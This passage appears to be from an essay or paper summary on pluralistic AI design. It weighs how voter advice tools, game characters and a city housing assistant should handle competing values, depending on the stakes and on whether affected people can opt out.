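One example is a voter advice application, which helps people compare political parties. The stakes are high because a biased tool could distort an election, but each voter casts her own vote, so the tool doesn't need to reach a shared answer. The paper considers Overton pluralism the most likely fit. It suggests taking the range of reasonable answers from a source curated by democratic institutions, trusted third parties or a group of political parties. However, a group of established parties would have little reason to include a new rival.

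The other use is characters in computer games. Players can easily stop playing, and two players don't need the same characters, so there is room for many versions. The paper recommends LoRA, a method of adapting models that takes little compute, partly for the diversity it allows. But the characters could spread harmful stereotypes, and the company has power over the communities it depicts, which can't escape a stereotype by declining to buy the game. A developer therefore has to consider how easily everyone affected, not just the users, can leave.

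If the consequences are mild and people can leave, separate or adjustable systems will often be enough, and a binding assembly would waste time. If people can leave but a mistake could be serious, they need to see the competing values and the range of views before they choose. Matching a population is the right aim for learning what people think, whatever the stakes, but it doesn't settle what to do about their views.

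Where people can't leave and have to live with one decision, the procedure should come first, along with a way to challenge the categories. Not everything has to be put to a vote. *The Right to AI* notes that the need for technical oversight or legal accountability can limit participation when the stakes are high. An engineer should determine whether a building is likely to collapse, and residents should be able to see her evidence and get a second opinion. But she has no special authority over whether to repair the building or replace it with flats.

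The housing assistant falls into this last group. The city can adopt only one plan for each site, the people living there have nowhere comparable to go, and demolition is permanent. The department should therefore arrange the appeal and reopen the definition of adequate housing before it pays for a more accurate survey. It will still need the survey, because without it the people hearing appeals might believe that most residents wanted to move.
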